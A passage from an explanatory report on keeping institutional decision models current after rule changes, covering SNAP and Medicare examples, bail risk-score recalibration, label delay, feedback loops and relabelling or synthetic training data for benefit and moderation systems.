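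Many real systems combine written rules with learned models. The agency's Insight software uses both to check draft disability decisions for about 30 possible quality problems. One check compares an age-related regulation cited in the draft with the claimant's recorded date of birth. If the age limit changed, an engineer could edit that check directly, while a learned part of the same program might need new examples. Glaze and colleagues compare maintaining such systems to the continuing training of staff, and warn that agencies often budget for software as though the work ended at delivery.

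Even systems that apply written rules can be updated late. On 4 July 2025, the United States widened the work requirements for its food assistance programme, SNAP. *USDA Updates SNAP ABAWD Rules Under One Big Beautiful Bill*, published by NAWDP, an association of workforce professionals, reports that the upper age limit for the requirement rose from 55 to 64, and that a child in the household now brings an exemption only if under 14, rather than under 18. Both changes alter a threshold, which is the easiest kind of change to code. Yet No Kid Hungry (2026), an anti-hunger campaign, lists the wider requirement as effective on signing but notes that the actual dates varied by state, depending on how long it took to update systems and train staff.

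Federal guidance also came later than the law. The Department of Agriculture issued a general memorandum, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), on 4 September and a detailed one on the exceptions, *SNAP Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025* (2025), on 3 October. In the first, the department promised to hold states harmless in its checks on payment errors, where appropriate, for 120 days from implementation. Counted from 4 July, that period ends on 1 November, the date NAWDP gives for the changes to take effect.

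These delays would cause problems for a learned model even if no state used one at the time. Suppose an engineer later collects SNAP decisions to train a model and treats every decision after 4 July 2025 as made under the new rule. Many decisions from that summer and autumn would follow the old rule, and states would have switched on different dates, so the model would learn a mixture of the two rules. The engineer needs the date each office began applying the change, which the statute doesn't contain.

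Even a single agency can change when a rule takes effect. The disability rule published in April 2024 gave 8 June as its effective date, but the Social Security Administration implemented it on 22 June. A system programmed from the published text would have wrongly applied the new rule for two weeks.

Unlike the disability rule, the SNAP change made fewer people eligible, so a stale model would keep approving people who no longer qualify. CBS News' *Millions of Americans are losing SNAP benefits* reports that more than five million people have lost food assistance since 2025, but that total doesn't separate those affected by the work requirement from people who left for other reasons.

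### Insurance: a new coverage rule or a new code?

Private insurers in the United States run Medicare Advantage plans for people entitled to Medicare, the public health insurance for older and disabled people. Since 1 January 2024, a federal regulation has required these plans to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria. They may use their own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established.

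Suppose a hospital patient meets Medicare's criteria for a stay in a skilled nursing facility. The patient's plan used to apply its own stricter criteria and send such patients home with visiting nurses, but it must now cover the stay. A model trained on the plan's earlier decisions would recommend refusing coverage. An approve-only tool, like the one described at the start, would pass the request to staff, and the patient would wait in the hospital for an answer.

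Some of the old refusals in such a plan's files may have been wrong when they were made. Medicare law already required plans to cover what traditional Medicare covers, and the regulation partly spells out that duty. An engineer who keeps all decisions from before 2024 as correct examples of the old rule could therefore preserve errors. A reviewer who knows Medicare's criteria at the time of each decision has to identify them, because the date alone doesn't show whether the rules allowed a refusal.

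A change in coding can look similar in a plan's accuracy figures but has a different cause. On 1 October 2015, American doctors and hospitals switched from ICD-9 diagnosis codes to ICD-10, and the number of codes rose from about 14,000 to about 68,000. The code for type 2 diabetes without complications, for example, went from 250.00 to E11.9. The patient's condition and the treatment the insurer ought to cover stayed the same. In the notation used earlier, the right outcome is still r(x), but the model receives a coded description, c(x), instead of x, and the switch changed only c.

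A model trained only on the old codes would not recognise the diagnosis on nearly every new claim. Depending on its design, it might stop working or treat a patient with diabetes as having no recorded illness. A changed coverage rule affects only some claims. After a coding switch, the old decisions are still correct examples, so an engineer can translate their codes and keep using them, but translating codes does not fix a model that has learned the wrong coverage rule.

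Old diagnosis codes can't always be fully translated into new ones, because the two systems sometimes record different facts. ICD-9 classified asthma mainly by its cause, while ICD-10 classifies it by severity. If an insurer covers a drug only for severe persistent asthma, the old code doesn't show who would qualify, and staff would have to check the medical notes. If the insurer introduces that coverage rule at the same time as the new codes, staff can't tell from accuracy figures alone whether the rule or the codes caused an error.

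### Why old bail records may overstate risk

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may receive a risk score. The score usually comes from a simple tool that adds up points for facts such as age at arrest or an earlier missed court date, then places the defendant in a band. Each band has a figure for how often earlier defendants in it missed a court date or were arrested again after release.

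A bail reform leaves these records accurate but can make them a worse guide, because a court that now sends text reminders did not send them in, say, 2010. The score estimates

p_t(x) = P(missed court date | x, released, conditions at time t)

where x stands for the facts about the defendant. With a benefit rule, a program can sometimes compute the new right outcome for an old file. Nobody can do that here, because nobody knows which of the defendants from 2010 would have come to court if they had received a reminder.

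Koepke and Robinson argue in *Danger Ahead* that bail reforms reduce missed court dates and new arrests, that current risk assessment tools rely on data from before those reforms or from places without them, and that courts don't update the tools with new outcomes. They call the resulting forecasts "zombie predictions". The scores will then overstate risk, and the chart that converts each score into a recommendation will recommend jail or strict supervision for people who would have done well without either. This may undo part of the reforms' benefit.

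There is good evidence that reminders work. In an experiment in 14 Nebraska counties, three kinds of postcard reminder all reduced missed court dates. In New York City, simple text messages reduced them by 21% and more informative ones by 26%. Jefferson County, Colorado, reported a larger difference, with 92% of defendants whom callers reached by telephone coming to court, compared with 73% of those they didn't reach. This is weaker evidence because people who answer the telephone may be more likely to come anyway.

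Bail reform as a whole is less certain to lower risk. Koepke and Robinson cite a study of Harris County, Texas, which estimated that immediately releasing 40,000 defendants held on the lowest bail would have prevented about 1,600 felonies and 2,400 misdemeanours, because time in jail makes later offending more likely. They also cite a study of Kentucky, where missed court dates and new crime rose slightly after reforms that included a new risk tool. Reform also changes who is in the data. When a court releases people it used to detain, the released group may become riskier on average even if each person in it has become less risky.

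The age of the data is easier to establish. Virginia's tool originally used cases from 1998 and 1999, and Ohio's used cases from 2006 and 2007. When New York City planned a new tool, its developers chose data from 2009 to 2015, before the city expanded supervised release to all its areas in March 2016. Only about 30% of pretrial programmes in a 2009 survey telephoned defendants to remind them of court dates, down from more than 40% in 1989.

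### Do the scores overstate risk?

Koepke and Robinson compared the projections for a Colorado tool with what happened in two of the state's counties. The table gives the percentage of released defendants who missed a court date. Band 4 is the riskiest.

| | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected | 5 | 15 | 23 | 49 |
| Denver, 2013 | 7 | 11 | 16 | 20 |
| Denver, 2014 | 5 | 14 | 16 | 23 |
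| Mesa, 2014 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 15 |

For band 4, the projection was more than twice the actual rate in Denver and more than three times the rate in Mesa. But the timing doesn't clearly show that the reform caused the gap. Colorado's governor signed the state's bail law in May 2013, and Denver's rate for band 4 was already only 20% that year. It did not fall in 2014. Denver had also placed about half of its defendants in the top two bands in 2012, before the law, although the designers expected about a third. If Denver's staff awarded points more freely, or its defendants differed from those in the original sample, band 4 would have contained lower-risk people even without the law.

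If reminders had reduced missed court dates for everyone, the rates in band 1, the lowest, should have fallen below the projection, but they stayed at 5% or rose to 7%. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used tool that its developers built from nearly 750,000 cases, shows a similar pattern. The highest of its six bands for missed court dates had a projected rate of 40% and an actual rate of 30% in places that tested the tool, while the lowest had a projected rate of 10% and an actual rate of 12%. This pattern appears when a score separates people less well in a new place than in the data its designers used. Reforms that help mainly high-risk defendants could also produce it, and these figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

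In September 2017, an order took effect directing judges in Cook County, which includes Chicago, to avoid money bail where possible and impose the least restrictive conditions. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* analysed court data on people released between October 2017 and December 2018. Of those with the highest PSA score for new crime, 24% faced new charges before their cases ended, compared with 55% who were arrested again in the data used to develop the tool. Of those flagged as likely to commit violence, fewer than 1% faced a new violent charge, compared with 7% in the development data.

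Part of this gap arises because the Chicago figures count charges while the development figures count arrests, and not every arrest leads to a charge. The defendants also differ. More than half of those whom Chicago's courts considered high-risk stayed in jail until their cases ended, so judges had probably released the less worrying ones. The development data also came from other jurisdictions, and there is no matching figure for Chicago before the order. The comparison is good evidence that Chicago's judges received exaggerated numbers, but it can't show how much of the exaggeration the reform caused.

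Scores do not overstate risk in every state. The Appeal reports that 14% of released defendants in New Jersey's highest risk category were arrested again for violent crimes in 2018. That is twice the rate for defendants flagged for violence in the data used to develop the PSA, although the two groups may not be defined in the same way. New Jersey released 96% of defendants, compared with 84% in Cook County and 69% in Kentucky. A court spokesman suggested that these differences in release rates explain part of the variation in rearrest rates.

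A study of people who grew up in Chicago provides a cleaner comparison over time. According to Harvard University's *How social change brings bias to predictive models*, Robert Sampson and his co-authors trained models on people born between 1979 and 1988 to predict who would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24. They then applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s. The models overpredicted arrest in all racial groups, by up to nearly 90%. An overprediction of 90% would mean, for example, predicting that 38% of a group would be arrested when 20% were.

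Because both groups came from the same city, differences between places can't explain the result. It supports Koepke and Robinson's argument that old data can overstate present risk by a large margin. It doesn't test their argument about bail reform, because the younger group grew up with falling crime and different policing, and the models predicted arrest over several years of youth, with no connection to a pending trial. If crime had risen, models trained on the older group could have understated risk.

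### Recalibrating a score

Matthew DeMichele, who led a study of the PSA in Kentucky, told The Appeal that courts could improve their tools by regularly recalibrating the scores to local conditions. Recalibration keeps the order in which a tool ranks people and corrects the probability attached to each score. In its simplest form, Denver would look up how many of its own recently released band 4 defendants missed court and tell judges 23% instead of 49%. A common method for scores that give a probability uses two numbers, a and b, estimated from recent local cases:

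logit(p_new) = a + b × logit(p_old)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. The number a raises or lowers everyone's odds by the same factor. Halving the odds turns a risk of 49% into 32% and a risk of 5% into 2.6%. The number b narrows or widens the spread between low and high scores. Denver would need both adjustments, because its lowest band stayed at 5% in 2014 while its highest fell far below the projection.

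Koepke and Robinson mostly agree with this. They write that prediction is "not necessarily objectionable" where courts track outcomes and update their models, and they say their argument extends earlier calls for periodic local testing. The dispute is mainly about whether courts will do this tracking and updating. New York City's pretrial services agency developed a tool in 2003 and, according to Harvard University, used it without an update until 2020. DeMichele himself doubts that many judges know how often defendants in their own courts fail to appear.

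Recalibration also can't repair a ranking that has become wrong. Text messages may help people without a stable address more than others, since a postcard might never reach them. If they used to miss the most court dates and now appear as often as everyone else, a correction applied to the whole band will leave their estimated risk too high and other people's too low. The court would have to re-estimate the points from cases after the reform. Both repairs need outcomes, which the court has only for people it released, so the people it detains most often contribute the least evidence about whether their scores are right.

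Correcting the percentage may not change the recommendation a judge receives. In Cook County, the highest PSA scores come with a recommendation to detain. Replacing 55% with 24% in the training materials would not change that recommendation unless the court also changed the chart that links scores to recommendations.

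## How fast does a model adapt by learning from new decisions?

The simplest way to keep a decision model current is to retrain it on new decisions as they come in. Officials apply the new rule, their decisions enter the training data, and the model's output for the affected cases eventually changes. How long this takes depends mainly on how many old decisions stay in the data and how much weight they carry in training.

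Assume that cases arrive at a steady rate, a constant share of them are affected cases, and officials apply the new rule correctly from the day it takes effect. The institution retrains the model continually. The model doesn't receive the date of a decision, so for an affected case it gives whichever outcome is more common among such cases in its training data. Let s be the number of years since the change.

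If the institution pools all its decisions and had T years of them when the rule changed, then s years after the change the pool contains T years of affected cases with the old outcome and s years with the new one. The new outcome becomes the majority among these cases once s exceeds T.

With a sliding window, the institution trains only on the last W years of decisions. When s years have passed since the rule change, the window holds s years of new outcomes and W − s years of old ones, so the model switches to the new rule when s passes W/2.

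The institution can also keep every decision but halve its weight every h years, so that a decision u years old counts for 2^(−u/h). With a long history, decisions from before the change carry a share 2^(−s/h) of the total weight s years after it. The model switches to the new rule when that share falls to one half, at s = h. If the history covers only T years before the change, the switch comes slightly earlier, at s = h × log₂(2 − 2^(−T/h)). For T = 10 and h = 1, the difference is about six hours.

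The table gives the results for T = 10, W = 3 and h = 1. The last two columns add a delay d before the first decisions under the new rule appear.

| Training data | Time to switch | Example | Time with delay d | Example with d = 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | T | 10 years | T + 2d | 11 years |
| Last W years | W/2 | 18 months | W/2 + d | 2 years |
| Weights halve every h years | about h | 1 year | about h + d | 18 months |

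Suppose the benefit program in the earlier example receives 10,000 applications a year, 600 of them between the old and new income limits. With no delay, the pooled model gives 6,000 people the wrong answer before it switches. The model with a three-year window gives 900 people the wrong answer, and the model with a one-year half-life gives 600. The pooled model also adapts more slowly as it accumulates data. If the limit rises again five years later, people between the second and third limits must wait 15 years for the model to switch, because by then the pool holds 15 years of refusals for their incomes.

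### Why new decisions arrive late

If officials keep issuing old-rule decisions during the delay d, the pooled time grows by 2d, because the pool gains d more years of old outcomes and the new outcomes then need an extra d years to outnumber them. If officials issue no decisions during the delay, the pooled time grows only by d.

Backlogs and transitional rules often cause the delay together. Suppose an agency takes eight months to decide a claim, and the old rule still governs claims made before the change. For eight months, nearly every decision will correctly follow the old rule. Appeals add more time if the institution trains only on final decisions, particularly when the parties dispute what the new rule means. Staff can also be slow to learn a new rule, as US states were with the new SNAP work requirements.

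Machine learning researchers call the wait for correct answers label delay. In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how much this delay lowers accuracy on streams of images that change over time. On one stream, the model had to work out where people had taken their photos. Its accuracy was 20.2% when labels arrived immediately and 11.7% when they arrived 100 steps late. A delay of ten steps caused about half of that drop. More computing power recovered only part of the loss, and none of 12 existing methods that also used the newest, unlabelled images did better than training on the late labels alone.

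The researchers' own method did better. It retrains the model on older labelled images that resemble the newest ones, which helps when the inputs are changing but wouldn't help if only the rule changed. An applicant with an income of $1,600 looks the same before and after the limit rises, so the most similar labelled case is likely to be an old refusal.

### When the assumptions fail

Giving the model the date can make the wait much shorter. A decision tree, which sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, could group applicants with incomes between $1,500 and $1,800 separately before and after the change, so the new decisions wouldn't have to outnumber the old ones. If the tree needs 30 examples to form a group, and there are 600 affected cases a year, it will have enough after about 18 days, plus the delay d. But a model that adds one term for income and another for the date can only raise or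 lower everyone's chances after the change, not just those of the affected applicants. The model also needs the date that determines which rule applies, which may be the date of the claim rather than the date of the decision.

Random mistakes in the labels don't change the average time of the switch, as long as officials get the same share of affected cases wrong before and after the change and that share is below half. Mistakes made only after the change delay the switch. Suppose the old decisions were all correct, but officials keep applying the old rule to a share e of affected cases after the change. The pooled time becomes T/(1 − 2e) and the window time W/(2(1 − e)). With e at 20%, the pooled model takes 16.7 years instead of 10, and the window model 22.5 months instead of 18.

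Individual mistakes matter more when affected cases are rare. If a change affects six applicants a year, one wrong decision after the change delays the switch by about two months with a window and four with a pool. Many models also group rare cases with similar, more common ones. If most cases in the group are unaffected by the change, the group's usual outcome may never change, however long the institution waits.

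An institution that tests each new version of its model on past cases can also reject a version that has adapted correctly. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), a paper on automated credit decisions, points out that when a supervisor reinterprets a rule, the stored test cases keep labels based on the old interpretation, so a correct adaptation looks like a loss of quality. If the test cases are spread evenly over the past three years, the model with a one-year half-life would adapt after a year but fail the test on affected cases for another six months.

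### What short windows cost

A shorter window adapts faster but discards useful examples of every rule that didn't change. On these figures, a six-month window would switch to the new rule in three months. But if an unaffected kind of case comes up ten times a year and officials decide it correctly 70% of the time, that window holds only five examples of it, and there is a 16% chance that most of them are wrong. The chance is below 2% with a three-year window and negligible with ten years of data.

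*Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a system that detects unusual data. The system adapted faster after a change when its training window held 100 examples than when it held 2,000, but it performed better in the end with the larger window.

Some methods adjust the window automatically. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes detectors that keep accumulating examples until they detect a change. However, *The Window Dilemma* (2026) notes that the vast majority of detectors leave the window size to the user, and that those based on a model's performance detect a change only if it affects that performance. A rule change that affects one case in a thousand would barely alter the model's overall performance.

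Institutions have an advantage because someone usually announces a rule change. If an engineer can identify the old cases it affects and delete only those, the model switches soon after the first new decisions arrive, and the examples of unchanged rules stay in the data. If the files are good enough to identify the affected cases, a program may also be able to relabel them without waiting for new decisions.

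### When officials follow the model

So far, this section has assumed that officials decide cases independently of the model. If they follow its outdated advice, their decisions repeat the old rule and become its next training data. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, describe a version of this loop in intensive care. A model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors switch the patient to palliative care, and the patient's death then enters the data as a correct prediction. The model can appear to be stable or even improving while it gets worse, because the hospital scores it against outcomes the model has influenced.

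Adam and colleagues use p for the probability that a wrong prediction becomes the recorded label. In a benefit agency, p is the share of affected cases in which an official who would have applied the new rule instead follows the model's old-rule advice. This changes the training data in the same way as officials applying the old rule by mistake, so p can replace e in the formulas above. With weights that halve every h years, the model takes about h × log₂((2 − 2p)/(1 − 2p)) years to switch to the new rule. The table gives this time in years, assuming no other delay.

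| Training data | p = 0 | p = 20% | p = 40% | p = 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions, T = 10 | 10 | 16.7 | 50 | never |
| Last 3 years | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 | never |
| Half-life of 1 year | 1 | 1.4 | 2.6 | never |

If the model decides cases alone, p is 100% and the old rule stays in place until someone intervenes. Where people decide, research on courts suggests that p may be well below half. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of studies of AI and judges, reports that judges in the first randomised field trial followed a risk score's recommendation 70% of the time. That figure overstates p, because judges would often have made the same decision anyway. Their error rates were not significantly different from those of judges without the score. In a laboratory experiment, participants changed their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice in only 7% of cases. But risk scores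 are a different kind of tool, and a clerk who processes dozens of similar claims a day may defer more than a judge does. The review notes that workload affects how much people rely on automated advice.

The 50% threshold depends on the model always giving the majority outcome. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates the alternative with photos of women who could be either nurses or doctors. If two thirds of the training labels are "nurse" and the photos don't show which job a woman has, a model that always picks the majority label calls every woman a nurse. A model that samples labels randomly in the training data's proportions calls two thirds of them nurses, which keeps the balance stable.

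After a rule change, a sampling model would occasionally give the new outcome as soon as new decisions arrived. With ten years of pooled data and p at 50%, it would give the new outcome in half of affected cases after 30 years, whereas a majority model would never switch. However, two applicants with identical facts could receive different advice by chance, which a benefit agency would struggle to justify.

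Taori and Hashimoto also prove that the loop stays stable if people keep adding labels. If each round adds m labels from people and k from the model, bias grows in total by at most (m + k)/m times the error that training can introduce in one round. Their proof assumes that people's labels follow the same pattern throughout, so it doesn't show how long a model takes to adapt to a new rule. When people follow a new rule and the model repeats the old one, a model that predicts the most common label switches to the new rule only if m is greater than k.

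*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that repeated retraining picks up influences on outcomes that don't depend on the model, even when they are weaker than the model's own influence. The difference arises partly because the paper analyzes numerical predictions, which can move a little with each round. A model that predicts the majority outcome doesn't change its prediction until the new outcome passes half. Officials who see only "refuse" can't tell that 40% of recent similar cases ended in approval, but a displayed probability would show them that something had changed.

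Short windows may make feedback worse. Adam and colleagues simulated repeated updates on income data and found that updating more often made no significant difference when they kept all the data. With a sliding window, frequent updates did significantly more damage, because the window eventually held only data from after the model came into use. The right answers never changed in these simulations, so the old data remained reliable. After a rule change, old data remains reliable only for cases the change doesn't affect. A short window therefore helps the model learn the new rule but protects it less from its own errors on those unaffected cases.

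Some tools keep staff from making some of the decisions that would correct the model. With the approve-only insurance tool described earlier, staff can correct the model by approving newly covered treatments, but they never see the requests for newly excluded treatments that the model wrongly approves. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, 2026) studies a related problem in lending, where a lender sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it accepted. Retraining on those cases alone can move the model in the wrong direction.

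### Could the law itself get stuck?

Crootof (2019) argues in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* that courts which combine judges with AI risk making the law harder to change. Judges develop the common law case by case, through many small changes in interpretation, few of them important on their own. Judges also learn from experience, and new judges replace old ones. Rules and procedures gain "a new kind of permanency" once a court translates them into software. Changing the software takes money and political effort, and people may not notice the choices built into it.

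Crootof thinks that letting judges override the system may not solve this. Courts would reserve overrides for exceptional cases, but when social values shift, outdated results appear in ordinary cases. Judges may also come to accept the system's limits as natural, or lose the skill and confidence to question it. She therefore calls for mandatory, regular updates with their own budget.

Fagan (2025), in *A View of How Language Models Will Transform Law*, is less worried, although he agrees that models must adapt where the law is changing. He expects AI to handle routine cases, which leave precedent unchanged, while people keep control of the few that create or reverse it. The disagreement is largely about where legal change comes from. Fagan's division of labour protects change that comes from a few landmark decisions. But if change builds up through routine cases, as Crootof describes, automating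 them removes the small departures from which a new rule would grow.

The lock-in argument is weaker for statutes and written policies because officials can consult a text outside the feedback loop. When Parliament ended the two-child limit, officials had a memo with instructions to disregard the order of the children, whatever a model trained on earlier awards might have recommended. Vague standards and common-law rules offer less protection against lock-in because past decisions supply much of their meaning.

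Appeals can break the loop when a binding ruling requires every official to stop following the model on that point, which lowers p for all later cases. Individual wins correct too few records to do this. If the agency wrongly refuses 600 people and 30 of them win on appeal, the training data still contain 570 wrong refusals. Appeals work poorly when the stale error favours the applicant, since someone who receives a benefit by mistake has no reason to appeal.

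*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains that this kind of feedback loop doesn't exist if the institution adds cases and labels to the training data independently of the decisions the model helped make. An agency could have officials decide a random tenth of cases without seeing the model's advice and train the model only on those, but it would then have 60 affected cases a year to learn from instead of 600. Adam and colleagues recommend something similar for hospitals, where doctors would record their opinion of each patient in a random sample before seeing the model's prediction, because asking them afterwards is unreliable.

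These remedies can prevent lock-in only if someone adopts them. New York City's long neglect of its bail tool suggests that Crootof is right not to leave updates to chance.

### What daily updates do not guarantee

Social media companies retrain much more often than courts do. Meta states in *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025) that it generally updates the training data for its hateful-conduct classifiers every day, partly with posts that users have reported. Daily retraining nearly eliminates the wait between model versions, but it doesn't change T, W, h or d. A model retrained every night on ten years of pooled decisions still takes ten years to switch, and retraining it every three months instead would add at most three months.

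Meta also says it reviews and updates its training data as its policies change. This could speed up adaptation considerably if it means removing or relabelling old examples, but the company gives no figures for how long old examples stay in the data or how soon a classifier's decisions change after a policy revision. Meta also plans to train the classifiers on samples of posts that its more advanced AI has acted on. OpenAI claims that a language model can adapt to a policy change within hours, so labels from Meta's AI could arrive sooner than those from human reviewers if it follows the current policy, but the classifiers will learn an old policy if the AI is still following one.

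Frequent updates also depend on accurate labels. The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026), a decision by the body that reviews Meta's moderation, concerns two posts from May 2025 that used monkey emojis to refer to Black people. A classifier judged one acceptable and took no action on the other because it couldn't confidently identify the language, which was English. Human reviewers then left both posts up on appeal, although Meta later agreed that both broke its rules. The policy already banned such comparisons, so a rule change didn't cause these errors. Meta trains its classifiers on human-reviewed reports, so mistakes like these can enter the training data as examples of acceptable posts.

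According to the Oversight Board, Meta audits its reviewers' work weekly and holds bi-weekly sessions where reviewers can ask about policy details. If reviewers need several sessions to apply a revised policy consistently, the classifiers will receive a mix of old-policy and new-policy labels every day until then.

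## How can a model be retrained before new decisions exist?

An institution usually knows a new rule before officials have decided any cases under it. Engineers can change the training data instead of waiting for those decisions. They can drop some old cases, change the outcomes of others to fit the new rule, or write hypothetical cases. They can then retrain the model from scratch, fine-tune the existing one, or train a separate component for the new period.

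### Dropping and relabelling old cases

Dropping every decision made before the change would leave nothing to train on when the rule takes effect. Dropping only the older ones can still make a model less accurate. In *ChronosLex*, Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024) split the training data for six legal classification tasks into an older and a more recent half, then tested models on documents from later years. Models trained on the recent half beat those trained on the older half by 0.3 to 5.3 points of macro-F1, but models trained on both halves scored another 0.5 to 3.6 points higher.

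Dropping only the affected cases removes far fewer examples, but engineers first have to find them. In the benefit program whose income limit rises from $1,500 to $1,800, they would delete the refusals of people between the two limits. The remaining files show approvals up to $1,500 and refusals above $1,800, with no examples in between. A decision tree typically places its threshold in the middle of such a gap, here at $1,650. If incomes are evenly spread, the model would still refuse 300 of the 600 newly eligible applicants each year. Deletion works better after a repeal, when similar cases may already show the right outcome, but a model cannot learn a new exception or category from it.

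Relabelling replaces the wrong outcome with the right one. A script can change those refusals to approvals, and a model retrained the same night, when the rule is one day old, can learn it from 6,000 examples drawn from ten years of cases.

If a script can't determine the new outcomes, people have to find and read the affected cases. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes how to do this in a moderation system that consults stored cases when it decides. After a policy revision, the system converts some representative examples into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for similar texts. It uses these and a keyword search to retrieve similar stored cases, and moderators correct the labels of those the revision affects.

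The same search can be run on a training set, but it has to find most of the affected cases. Let f be the share it finds and c the share of those that reviewers relabel correctly. If the missed cases resemble the ones found, a model that predicts the majority outcome will follow the new rule only when f × c exceeds one half. If the search finds 70% and reviewers relabel 80% of those correctly, 56% of the affected cases carry the new outcome, and the model follows the new rule. If the search finds 60% and reviewers are equally accurate, only 48% carry the new outcome, and the model still follows the old rule.

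In a test of image moderation, *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that people can easily misjudge even a well-labelled image when a small policy clause changes the right answer. Expert reviewers are more reliable, but they are expensive and scarce. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models labelled adult content about as well as one non-expert, but less well than experts. Pinterest also ties every label to a fixed version of its policy, so engineers can find the labels made before a change.

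*CoPE* (2025) describes a way to reduce the manual work. Its developers had a language model reword a policy without changing its meaning, labelled the same content automatically under both wordings, and reviewed the mismatches by hand. An institution could do the same with a new rule, so that its reviewers spend their time on the doubtful cases. They would miss any case that the labelling tool got wrong under both wordings.

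Relabelling also removes the old rule from the training data, though that rule may still govern pending claims. Engineers can avoid this by including each affected file twice, once with the old outcome and a date before the change, and once with the new outcome and a date after it. A model that takes the date as an input can then learn both rules.

### Writing synthetic cases

Synthetic cases can help when old files lack the decisive fact or the rule creates a new category. For the carers' exemption described earlier, engineers could write applications from carers with incomes above the limit and label them as approvals. The rule must be clear enough to determine the outcome of each invented case. Engineers also have to guess what real carers' applications will look like, and the model learns from those guesses.

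Language models can write such cases in large numbers. Prior and colleagues used one to create the questions for their test of German law. Their program picked a provision with an amendment that took effect after a chosen date and paired the new version with the previous one. The language model checked that the amendment had changed the substance, then wrote a case, dated after the amendment, whose answer depended on the new version. The method would also suit training because it produces only cases affected by the change. However, experts validated all 312 questions in the benchmark, and doing the same for a training set of many thousands would be expensive.

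In *Autodata* (2026), one AI agent extracts a principle from a legal document, and another invents a client whose situation the principle governs and writes a marking guide. The instructions allow only documents that explain why the principle applies. Judicial opinions usually include this explanation but statutes often don't, so the method is better suited to cases where a court overrules a precedent than to those where a legislature amends a statute.

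*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cautions that synthetic legal data needs careful curation because language models handle legal nuance poorly. Better models may reduce that problem, but when a standard is vague, the label on an invented case is still only a forecast of how the case would be decided. Training the decision model on such labels treats forecasts as settled outcomes.

### A moderation system trained without real violations

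Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026), researchers at Meta, tested how far synthetic cases can replace real ones. Their paper, *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, divides moderation between two models. A content model turns an advertisement and its linked web page into two written summaries. A policy model then decides whether the ad is misleading, using only these summaries and a description of the policy. After a policy change, engineers can retrain the policy model on text alone. Retraining a conventional system that handles images and video typically takes weeks, including the time to collect and label data.

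Synthetic violations are also easier to make in this system, because altering a summary is much easier than altering a video. A third model received the policy and real, honest ads, and wrote summaries of landing pages that did not match the ads. Some contradicted the ad, while others made exaggerated promises or directed users to the wrong action. The model also wrote harmless paraphrases and borderline cases, and labelled all the examples itself. It wrote four to six extra examples for each real ad.

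In each of three training rounds, the researchers trained the policy model and then adjusted the content model to write summaries that the policy model classified correctly. One version of the system learned from both honest and misleading real ads. Another learned from honest real ads only, so all its examples of violations were synthetic. The table gives F1 scores on about 2,000 ads whose labels experts had corrected.

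| System | Misleading ads | Honest ads |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with the policy in its prompt | 91.78 | 64.14 |
| Synthetic violations only, after round 1 | 92.28 | 74.28 |
| Synthetic violations only, after round 3 | 93.58 | 78.21 |
| Real and synthetic violations, after round 3 | 93.73 | 79.25 |

On misleading ads, the version without real violations came within 0.15 points of the full-data version. The scores on honest ads are more informative, because on misleading ads the untrained model already scored 91.78 and full training added less than two points. On honest ads, the version without real violations gained 14.1 points, compared with 15.1 for the full version. That one-point difference may not mean much, since the full version's score dropped to 72.25 in the second round before rising to 79.25.

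The first round is also relevant to an institution that needs a quick update, because training only the policy model produced 10.1 of the 14.1 points. The rest came in later rounds, after the researchers had also retrained the content model.

The experiment simulated a new policy by withholding real violations of an unchanged policy on misleading ads. The researchers still had honest ads labelled under that policy, whereas after a real revision someone would have to check which old ads still comply. The untrained model's high score also suggests that it could already judge fairly well whether an ad was misleading, so a revision that reversed a familiar judgment would be a harder test.

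The content model's summaries could also delay a new policy. If the policy bans ads that hide the price of a subscription, and the summaries leave out prices, the policy model can't apply the ban until engineers change the summaries. The study covers one task on internal data, so it supports using synthetic violations to launch a policy but doesn't show that they can override what a model learned under an old one.

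### Fine-tuning in date order

Fine-tuning on the new examples takes less computation than retraining on everything, but it can damage what the model learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If the benefit agency fine-tuned its model only on the 6,000 relabelled approvals, the model could learn to approve everyone.

Santosh and colleagues introduced chronological training for legal classifiers. They sort the documents by date, divide them into periods and train a model on the first period. They then fine-tune the same model on the second period alone, then on the third, and so on. Because the model learns from the newest documents last, they influence it more than they would in conventional training, which shuffles all the documents together.

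Two of the six tasks assign topics to British legislation and two to European Union legislation. The other two predict, from judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which articles the court found violated and which the applicant alleged were violated. The table gives macro-F1 scores on the latest years. The last column shows scores with replay, which stores some earlier documents and mixes them into later training.

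| Task | Shuffled | Date order | Date order with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK legislation, 18 topics | 75.0 | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| UK legislation, 69 topics | 54.9 | 55.2 | 55.9 |
| EU legislation, 21 topics | 67.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| EU legislation, 127 topics | 44.2 | 45.0 | 45.4 |
| Human rights, violations found | 53.3 | 52.4 | 55.9 |
| Human rights, violations alleged | 51.9 | 50.8 | 49.3 |

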